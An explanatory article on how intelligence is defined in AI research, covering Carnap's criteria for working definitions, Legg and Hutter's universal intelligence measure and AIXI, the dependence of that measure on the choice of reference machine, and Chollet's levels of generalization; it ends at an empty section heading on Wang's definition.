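# Intelligence as acquiring skills and achieving goals under unknown conditions

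## What a definition of intelligence is for, and the terms it uses

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) define intelligence as the ability to gain skills and use them to reach goals under conditions that neither the system nor its makers foresaw.

Suppose a woman who wants a cup of coffee finds an elaborate espresso machine in her rented flat, with no manual. She pulls a lever, sees steam, works out which chamber takes the water, and after a few failures can make coffee whenever she likes. She had a goal, she gained a skill to reach it, and nobody had prepared her for that machine. A barista who has used the same model for ten years would make better coffee but would gain no new skill by doing so. If a tenant fiddled with the levers for no purpose, an observer could not tell success from failure.

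The best-known mathematical versions of the definition stress different parts of it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) rate an agent by how well it reaches goals across a very large range of environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rates a system by how efficiently it turns knowledge and practice into new skill. Both are what philosophers of science call working definitions.

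### Judging a working definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people already use a word, from a working definition, which states how a researcher intends to use it and so gives the research a target. Wang writes that, by a dictionary definition, AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use that definition to decide whether a paper belongs in the journal, but it gives no guidance to a team trying to build something.

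Different targets lead to different machines. Some researchers want to copy the structure of the brain, while others want to imitate human behaviour, solve hard problems, reproduce separate mental functions such as planning, or find a general principle of rational action. Wang argues that progress on one of these need not bring progress on another. Even a perfect simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, since human behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience. Chollet thinks that AI researchers who left their definition unstated relied on old assumptions instead, and he cites their long fascination with beating people at board games.

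Wang takes his criteria for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 needed an exact meaning for "probability". Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether such a definition was right or wrong, because the everyday concept behind it is imprecise. He asked instead whether it was more satisfactory than other definitions, comparing them on similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

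The similarity criterion excludes definitions that stray too far from what people ordinarily mean by a term. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's criteria to six definitions and gives an extreme example of failure, which is defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. That time is easy to measure but has nothing to do with intelligence. Carnap allowed some departure from ordinary use. For example, people once counted whales and seals as fish, and zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that served science better. Wang wants a definition of intelligence that includes an average human being and excludes an ordinary sorting program. It should not require human biology or history, since that would rule out intelligent machines and animals in advance.

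Because a definition should be exact, it is better not to explain "intelligence" through words that are just as vague, such as "mind", "thinking" or "understanding". A formula helps, but Wang points out that people still have to interpret it. For example, the axioms of probability completely fix the mathematical meaning of "probability", but its applications remain controversial.

Fruitfulness separates a working definition from a dictionary entry. A fruitful definition helps a designer decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out. Chen judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can feasibly run the test that the definition implies, and whether those who do better on the test also do better in similar situations outside it. Simplicity comes last, since Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that otherwise did about equally well.

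These criteria conflict. Speed at solving 1,000 equations would be a simple and exact measure, but it is far from what people mean by intelligence. Wang concludes that choosing a definition is a compromise in which each researcher decides how much weight to give each criterion. For example, Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, while *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to him, proposes a slightly larger role for success at tasks. This would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

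Chollet presents his own definition in the same spirit, as something researchers can aim at and build tests on. He does not claim that it is the "one true" definition or expect everyone to agree on it.

### Where the definition comes from

The emphasis on new situations is older than AI. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, which he also described as the ability to adapt to circumstances. Later psychologists mentioned novelty explicitly. W. V. Bingham used "intelligence" to mean an organism's ability to solve new problems, and J. Drever wrote of a capacity to meet novel situations or to learn to do so. H. Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

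*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The AI researchers write more about goals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Legg and Hutter found three recurring ideas in the definitions: an individual interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails with respect to some goal, and can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

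The collection is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Legg and Hutter already had their formal measure when they published it, and their own definition is one of the 71 entries. Several entries fit the summary badly. L. M. Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and E. Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Still, the list shows that the summary is close to a good deal of expert usage, as the criterion of similarity requires.

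The summary also doesn't mention learning or surprise, but Legg and Hutter regard both as implied. In *Universal Intelligence*, they start from psychologists' emphasis on learning and experience, and argue that a person who already knew everything about an environment would have nothing to learn in it, so the environment must include situations the person could not have anticipated. More recent authors include novelty in the definition itself. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe both human and artificial intelligence as a maximal capacity to complete novel goals, through perceptual and cognitive processes in people and computational processes in machines.

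### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists have long distinguished the ability to cope with something new from the competence a person has already built up. Raymond Cattell gave the two their usual names in 1943. Fluid intelligence is a general ability to see relations between things, whether familiar or not. Crystallized intelligence consists of habits of judgement "long established in a particular field". Fluid ability first produced these habits, but they no longer depend on it. The tenant at the espresso machine relies mostly on fluid intelligence, and the barista on crystallized.

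The idea was only partly Cattell's. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, examined the letters between Cattell and the psychologist Donald Hebb and concluded that Cattell had adopted and renamed Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Hebb had tested epilepsy patients in Montreal after brain surgery. One man's IQ score rose from 83 to 94 after surgery on both frontal lobes. Hebb did not believe that such operations left the intellect untouched, and decided that the standard tests did not detect the damage. He later suggested that a person may need intellectual power to produce a better response for the first time, but not to keep producing it.

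Chollet uses this distinction to split Legg and Hutter's summary into two parts. "Achieving goals" describes skill at tasks, which he matches to crystallized intelligence. "In a wide range of environments" describes generality and adaptation, which he matches to fluid intelligence. An agent that isn't told the tasks in advance can do well across them only by learning new ones. On his reading, the summary joins two ideas that other definitions often separate, and a researcher can pursue the first while neglecting the second.

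The difference matters when judging whether a young child, who learns fast, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. Legg and Hutter treat this as a question of time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience. Solving it eventually may take very little intelligence, since blindly trying a vast number of solutions might be enough. They take intelligence to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

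Chen objects that definitions based on learning efficiency imply that intelligence declines with age, because children learn better than adults in many studies. Cattell would have partly agreed, since he held that fluid ability grows until adolescence and then slowly declines, but he also held that adults reach their best performances through crystallized ability. The objection therefore counts against learning efficiency as an account of everything people mean by "intelligence", but much less against it as an account of fluid intelligence.

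Most standard IQ tests are what Legg and Hutter call static, meaning that they consist of one-off problems and do not directly measure learning. A person with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may score poorly. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt so the person can adjust. Dynamic tests cost more and give the examiner more chances to bias the result, which is one reason they are still rarely used on people. A program can act as the examiner when the test is for a machine.

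### Tasks, environments, skill, priors and scope

Chollet defines a **task** as a source of situations together with a rule for scoring responses to them. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation. Legg and Hutter use the term **environment** for whatever an agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They chose to use rewards because a machine, like a dog, cannot be assumed to understand spoken instructions, and dogs can be trained with treats instead. They acknowledge the drawback that an agent may do badly either because it cannot solve the problem or because it has not yet found out what the problem is.

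Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with a game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a different guess may pay better, and an intelligent player would notice this after some rounds and switch.

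**Skill** is how well a system, or a program it has produced, performs on a particular task. Chollet measures it as the average total score over all the test runs that the task could generate. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system in his sense, and the finished network that plays one of those games is a "skill program", a frozen copy of what the system could do at that moment.

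**Priors** are the task-relevant information that a system has before it starts to learn the task. The tenant already knew that coffee needs hot water and that levers operate machines. Knowing the history of Italian opera would have added little to her priors, because it has little to do with making coffee. **Experience** is the task-relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning, such as the discovery that the left lever releases steam. Two systems can reach the same skill with very different amounts of either, and Chollet considers the one that needed less to be more intelligent.

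**Scope** is the set of tasks used to measure intelligence. Chollet restricts it to tasks that matter to people because, he argues, we currently have no meaningful way to assess any others. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed limit.

### Algorithmic complexity

To turn words such as "simple" and "relevant information" into numbers, both definitions use **algorithmic complexity**, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In symbols,

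$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where $x$ is the string, $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits, and $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer that runs it.

Compare these two strings of twenty digits:

- 01010101010101010101
- 01101000111010111001

The program "print 01 ten times" produces the first string. The second looks like the record of twenty coin tosses, and the obvious program for it spells out every digit. The two programs differ little in length because the instruction to repeat also takes up space, but the difference becomes very large for longer strings. For a million digits, the first program only needs "ten" changed to "500,000", while a program for a million coin tosses will almost certainly be about a million bits long.

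There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can have a program that short.

The choice of computer affects a string's complexity only up to a constant, because one general-purpose computer can imitate another by using a translating program. Switching computers adds at most the length of that program to the complexity of any string. This seldom matters for strings of a million digits, but for strings of twenty digits the added length can exceed the difference in complexity between them.

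Chollet also needs a relative version, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs one string when given another as input. For example, a record of a million coin tosses and the same record reversed are each highly complex, but a very short program can produce either one from the other. The relative version lets him measure how much of a task's solution a system already contains.

No program can compute algorithmic complexity for every string. Suppose one could, and it were 100,000 bits long. A programmer could then add a few lines that go through all strings in order, find the first with a complexity above one million bits, and print it. The whole program would be only slightly longer than 100,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. A larger threshold leads to the same contradiction for a longer program. The length of any program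 that prints a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists.

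## Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a formula for any agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They call this quantity **universal intelligence**.

### From the sentence to the formula

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action $a$. After two cycles, the history is $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2$. The agent, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The environment, written $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. For example, in the two-coin game with fair coins, $\mu$ gives a guess of "one head" a 1/2 chance of earning the reward and "two heads" a 1/4 chance. The framework doesn't specify how the agent works internally, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing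 buttons.

Measuring success is harder, because an agent can do well early or late. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads 936 to 900.

A common solution is to shrink rewards the further away they are. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten cycles away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Any fixed rate builds in a planning horizon like this, and some task will always need a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then determines for itself how much early and late rewards matter. The value of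 an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect there:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,] \le 1$$

The symbol $\mathbf{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways the interaction might go, with likelier ones counting for more.

The "wide range" consists of every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer can calculate. These environments can involve chance, so a series of coin tosses qualifies: a very short program can specify that heads and tails are equally likely, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because no computer could run a test in them. Some people object that the physical universe may be uncomputable. Legg and Hutter reply that standard physics contains no uncomputable laws, and that a computable approximation would be very accurate even if someone discovered one.

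An infinite number of environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

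They measure an environment's simplicity by its algorithmic complexity $K(\mu)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of agent $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of all the admitted environments. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

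Complexity here is different from difficulty. An extremely complicated environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations of what they observe.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Some unequal weighting is mathematically unavoidable. If the weights on an infinite list have a finite sum, they must shrink towards zero, so any measure of this kind has to give almost all environments negligible weight. But the weights don't have to halve with each additional bit, and the simplest environments need not be the ones people care about.

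### From simple learners to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low, though above zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It does well at chess but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A very simple learner scores higher than both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks one at random.

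This learner misses some easy patterns. One environment gives a reward only when the agent switches between "up" and "down". The learner's table has no entry for its own previous action, so it cannot represent the rule, but an agent with a slightly longer memory can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then get a much larger one by sliding down. An agent has to add up the next two rewards to see that climbing is better. Such memory and foresight generally raise the score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. They thought a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

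AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, ranks highest. It starts with every computable environment $\mu$ as a hypothesis about the one it is in, weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the weight of the others. It then calculates the reward each course of action would bring under every hypothesis and takes the action with the highest weighted average.

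Suppose that only three environments were possible, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. AIXI would at first consider the simplest much more likely than the others. If it then saw something impossible in that environment, it would rule that environment out and give the 5-bit one a probability of 97%, since the 5-bit environment has 32 times the weight of the 10-bit one. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later.

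AIXI has the highest score by construction. An agent's universal intelligence is its average reward over all environments, weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximize that average. AIXI also predates the measure, which Legg and Hutter derived from a ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to fit AIXI's equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the best agent for any given set of weights has maximal intelligence under those weights, and calls this unsurprising for the same reason. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

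The agent that does best on average can still lose in a particular case, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote. In an example from the 2007 paper, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if they sometimes fail.

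### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. An invented example with two agents and three environments shows how much the choice of machine can matter.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
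| Third | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The scores are

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{8} + \frac{0.2}{32} + \frac{0.1}{1024} \approx 0.119$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.5}{8} + \frac{0.9}{32} + \frac{0.9}{1024} \approx 0.092$$

Agent A has the higher weighted score, even though B has the higher plain average (0.77 against 0.40), because the first environment counts four times as much as the second and 128 times as much as the third.

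Now suppose that another reference machine has a built-in command for the second environment. On this machine the second environment has a complexity of 3 bits and the first has 5. Agent A's score falls to about 0.053 and B's rises to about 0.129, so B leads, although neither agent has changed. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a constant number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight, and here two bits were enough to reverse the order.

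Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that a change of machine could reorder agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it can be. A universal prior, in their terms, is a set of starting weights that gives every computable environment some weight above zero. (They use a slightly larger class of environments and discount later rewards, but the measure has the same structure.)

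Leike and Hutter's main construction is a "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a program could carry out, such as always doing nothing, they describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call "hell". Some reference machine gives this environment about 99% of the weight. An AIXI built on that machine expects less than 0.01 reward from any deviation, so it will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary environment, so it never discovers its mistake.

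One of the resulting theorems, "Some AIXIs are Stupid", shows that an AIXI with dogmatic starting weights can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any policy that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, a dogmatic AIXI may stick to a policy that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing. Hutter had earlier proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every agent, so the result does not set AIXI apart. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the reference machine.

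A bad choice of reference machine harms a pure predictor much less than an agent. A predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so the evidence eventually outweighs its starting weights. It can still make a very large number of mistakes before that happens, as Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. Young proposes a predictor that assigns weight to all the possible reference machines and updates those weights from a set of training sequences, and proves that its average excess error shrinks to zero as the set grows. An agent only sees the results of the actions it takes, so more data will not help a dogmatic AIXI that never tries other actions.

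Extra exploration would help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. But exploration can be risky. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually learns to act well on any reference machine, but only by trying actions that it knows are very likely to be dangerous. Better exploration also wouldn't make the measure itself any less dependent on the reference machine.

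Agreeing on a natural reference machine would solve this problem, but nobody has found one. One proposal was to use a stable average over all machines, weighted by how easily they can simulate each other, but this average was proved not to exist. Another is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. The standard machine would still have to be chosen, and the requirement may not exclude much. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine in the example above needs at most seven extra bits to simulate an ordinary one.

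These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The ranking of Deep Blue and the simple learners would probably stay the same under any reasonable choice of machine. But the result shows that a universal intelligence score is meaningless until someone specifies the machine. Genewein and colleagues see the freedom to choose a machine as useful, because a researcher who thinks that "all computable environments" is too broad can pick one that gives more weight to the environments people care about, without excluding any.

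### Computability, cost, learning and cockroaches

No program can calculate universal intelligence, because it depends on algorithmic complexity, which no program can calculate. Chen adds that no one can list every environment and task, so the results from any sample may be biased. Legg and Hutter reply with a comparison to randomness. Mathematicians count an infinite sequence as random only if it has no significant regularity of any kind, but in practice statisticians can test for only some kinds. If randomness were defined as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. For example, someone testing intelligence could sample environments and replace algorithmic complexity with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

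This defends the definition well as a statement of what intelligence is, but it is less helpful to anyone who needs a number, because there is no general way to know how far an estimate is from the true score. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which human-level AI is one point and AIXI is the upper end. They say they do not use it literally.

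The formula also leaves out how much computation an agent uses. The agent and environment take turns, so an agent that needs a thousand years for each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Some researchers, including Wang, build limits on resources into their definitions. Legg and Hutter consider this either superfluous or wrong. If limited resources are a basic fact about the world, every real agent is already subject to them. If limited resources are not a basic fact, and someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that people don't ordinarily judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller.

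The rat example shows that ability and efficiency are separate, and Legg and Hutter agree that researchers should care about both. If two AI systems reach the same results but one costs a thousand times as much, universal intelligence does not distinguish between them, so a buyer would need a separate measure of efficiency.

The formula has no term for learning, which counts only through the reward it brings. An agent with the right answers built in would score at least as well as one that worked them out. Leike and Hutter use this in a proof, with a table that lists what AIXI would do in each possible situation for a set number of steps and then repeats one fixed action. With enough steps, the table's score can come as close to AIXI's as one likes. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that a machine could pass for intelligent without being so. Legg and Hutter reply that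 such a table would be impossibly large, and that if someone did build it, it would have an amazing ability to solve problems, which is all they want to measure.

Defenders of the formula can also say that it rewards fast learning. Total reward is limited, and in some environments most of it comes early. In the up-and-down environment each successive reward is half the one before, so an agent that misses the first three loses seven-eighths of the total. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fairer to compare it with a method for training AI systems, over that method's whole lifetime, than with a finished model. Even so, we cannot tell from an agent's score how much it learned and how much its makers built in. This matters a great deal to anyone who thinks, like Chollet, that intelligence is the ability to gain new skills, though it matters little to an engineer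 who only wants a capable machine.

Readers of the one-sentence definition often object that it makes cockroaches and viruses very intelligent, since they feed and multiply in many environments. Chen mentions viruses that infect several species, tardigrades that survive freezing and high pressure, and small jumping spiders that hunt different prey in different ways. Legg and Hutter noticed the problem themselves and joked that if survival were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

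The objection works against the sentence but is much weaker against the formula. An "environment" in the formula is a problem with its own reward, whereas a kitchen and a sewer are two places where a cockroach pursues the same few goals. Surviving a frost earns no reward in an environment that rewards guessing how two coins will land. The sentence would avoid the objection if it referred to a wide range of goals as well as environments. The formula already covers both because each environment comes with its own goal. The jumping spider is a fairer example because it does adjust its actions to the problem it faces, but a graded measure can give the spider a low score.

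### Where the goals come from

An agent in this framework doesn't choose its goal, which is always to collect reward from the environment. Legg and Hutter admit that this is artificial. Reward is really an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, so it would seem to belong inside the agent. But an agent with full control over its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they treat that system as part of the environment.

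*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI by giving the agent a utility function instead of rewards. The function assigns a value to every possible history of actions and observations. For a best policy to exist, the function must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have little effect on the value. Utility functions allow many more kinds of goal than rewards do, but the designer still has to supply the function.

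Fixed rewards also make it hard to compare people with machines. Chen, discussing reward maximization as a separate definition, points out that the same reward matters more to some subjects than to others. In a puzzle game, an AI agent may aim only for a high score while a person gives up some points to have more fun. The person's lower score would then partly reflect their preferences, not just their ability.

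The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". His emphasis is nearly the opposite of Legg and Hutter's, though the definitions sound similar, because their formula gives simple environments the most weight. In the worked example, agent B's great superiority in the 10-bit environment added less than 0.001 to its score. Someone who followed Goertzel and cared mainly about that environment would prefer B on either reference machine. Legg and Hutter still doubt that Goertzel sees any serious conflict, since he has claimed that a system of his could in principle do arbitrarily well by the ranking on which their measure is based.

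Goertzel's version is closer to what people usually admire in an intelligent person, and it directs attention to real-world problems. But it is less exact, because it does not specify how to measure complexity or combine results from different environments. Chen warns that definitions that rely on words like "complex" can be interpreted arbitrarily. A complex environment may also be easy, for example if every action earns the maximum reward.

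Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think both versions are wrong to assume from the start that there is an agent with a clear boundary and certain abilities, an environment that exists independently of it, and a definite goal. They think intelligence is also involved in the process that produces these things. A goal defines a problem, which someone or something must first find or form. Their example is babies, who learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear. They propose to ask what it means to become intelligent, and use the term **open-ended intelligence** for the process in which agents, goals and a meaningful world gradually take shape together.

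They also consider whether a "universal goal" that included every possible goal could rescue the standard definition, and conclude that the idea is absurd because any series of actions that served some goals would harm others. But Legg and Hutter's formula evaluates an agent in one environment at a time, and the rewards there show which goal applies, so the agent never has to pursue all goals at once. (Some recent tests likewise require the player to work out the aim of a game.) The argument is stronger when an agent must act before it has any evidence. One environment might give the maximum reward forever if the agent's first move is "left" and nothing if it is "right", while another does the reverse. No agent can do well in both, and only the weights, which depend on the reference machine, determine which matters more.

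Weinbaum and Veitas also argue that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals may only take shape during the interaction. This is too strong, because the formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones with other agents. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a narrower gap, which is that AIXI cannot consider that its environment might contain another AIXI, or that it is itself part of the environment, because it is uncomputable. They credit the framework in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with addressing both problems by letting the agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

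The objection still holds in one respect, because the formula gives no credit for choosing goals well. It credits useful subgoals, such as learning what a lever does in order to make coffee, only because they lead to reward. The formula applies to the woman with the espresso machine only once she wants coffee. Anyone who believes that deciding what is worth doing is a large part of intelligence will find the measure incomplete. The concept of open-ended intelligence includes that part but provides no way to tell whether one system has more open-ended intelligence than another. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly", which makes it a poor working definition by Carnap's standard of exactness.

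### Chen's verdict

In his January 2026 comparison of six definitions, Chen places Legg and Hutter's in a group that treats intelligence as successful adaptation to environments. He rates the group highly for simplicity and calls it among the closest to a consensus, citing a survey in which 56% of respondents endorsed Wang's definition, the most popular of nine. But Wang's definition differs from Legg and Hutter's. Chen finds the group unsatisfactory overall because it is too broad, cannot explain why planning for the future is intelligent, and would require adding up results from environments that nobody can list. He considers counting only successes that come from an individual's beliefs and desires, but decides this would make the definition less exact and harder to test.

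Chen's complaint about planning does not apply to the formula. The playground slide is a small test of planning, and AIXI looks ahead over all possible futures. Chen prefers to define intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". AIXI also predicts the results of each action and chooses the one that brings the most reward, so his proposal is closer to Legg and Hutter's theory than his criticism suggests. The main difference is that he defines benefit partly by the subject's own beliefs and desires, while their formula uses an external reward.

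## What makes conditions unknown

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent the same score whether the agent worked out how an environment behaves or was built by people who already knew. Anyone who defines intelligence as success under unknown conditions therefore has to specify what is unknown and to whom.

### Degrees of novelty

The mildest case of unknown conditions is a new instance of a familiar task, such as a photograph of a cat that an image classifier has never processed. A robot that makes coffee in one kitchen faces a new task of a familiar kind when it has to make coffee in another. A task can also be of a new kind, as algebra was for the first people who attempted it. Sometimes even the rules and the goal are hidden. Someone playing an unfamiliar board game without instructions has to find out what the pieces can do and what counts as winning.

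Chollet defines "generalization" as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and distinguishes several levels of it. **Local generalization** covers new instances of a familiar task. In his example, a program learns from many labelled photographs of cats and dogs and then sorts new ones. Its developers know that each new photograph will show a cat or a dog, but not which.

**Broad generalization** means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. **Extreme generalization** means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. People can do this. Their minds evolved to solve problems of survival, but they can also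 learn the piano and linear algebra. In 2019, Chollet doubted that any AI system had reached even the broad level. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game is at the bottom of the scale. It does not generalize at all, because nothing about the game is uncertain.

Rules and goals can be hidden at any level. The woman with the espresso machine knew her goal but not how the machine worked. Legg and Hutter's agents start with no information about their goal or their environment, although rewards show them how well they are doing. In Chollet's framework, the feedback after a response may reveal the whole score, part of it or nothing.

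Success in familiar cases is a poor guide to how far a system can generalize. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may reach the hardware store faster, but Beth will do better when they have to drive somewhere new. The essay also treats generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess. Variants of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, also excelled at chess and Atari video games, though none of these programs could fetch milk from a shop.

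### New to the system, or to its makers as well

Chollet uses **system-centric generalization** to mean success in situations that are new to the system, and **developer-aware generalization** to mean success in situations that are new to both the system and its developers. The two are the same if the developers count as part of the system.

A chess program often reaches positions that nobody has seen before, so it generalizes within chess. But Deep Blue's engineers knew the rules of chess in advance and wrote a procedure for searching through possible moves. If the rules had changed, the engineers would have had to study the new game and rewrite the program.

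In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Suppose an engineer studies twenty such puzzles, works out their rules and codes them into a program, which then solves eighty more. Although the program's system-centric generalization looks remarkable because all eighty puzzles were new to it, the engineer had already solved the problem in its general form. Chollet concludes that the only intelligence at work is the engineer's.

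Legg and Hutter had a similar worry about giving IQ tests to machines. A machine made of separate algorithms for completing shapes, continuing number sequences and solving verbal analogies might earn a respectable score and still be almost useless at anything else. Psychologists can safely assume that a person is not built this way.

A test of developer-aware generalization has to keep its tasks secret from the developers as well as the system. Chollet points out that some tests of game-playing programs use levels the program has not seen, but give developers the software that generates the levels. The developers can then produce as much practice material as they like, so the test measures only local generalization.

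People meet the stricter standard if we treat evolution as their developer. They build skyscrapers and moon rockets, which their distant ancestors never encountered and natural selection could not have prepared them for. The standard is hard to check for machines, because nobody can list everything a team of developers has seen, and a large model's training data may contain the test itself.

### Wang: insufficient knowledge and resources

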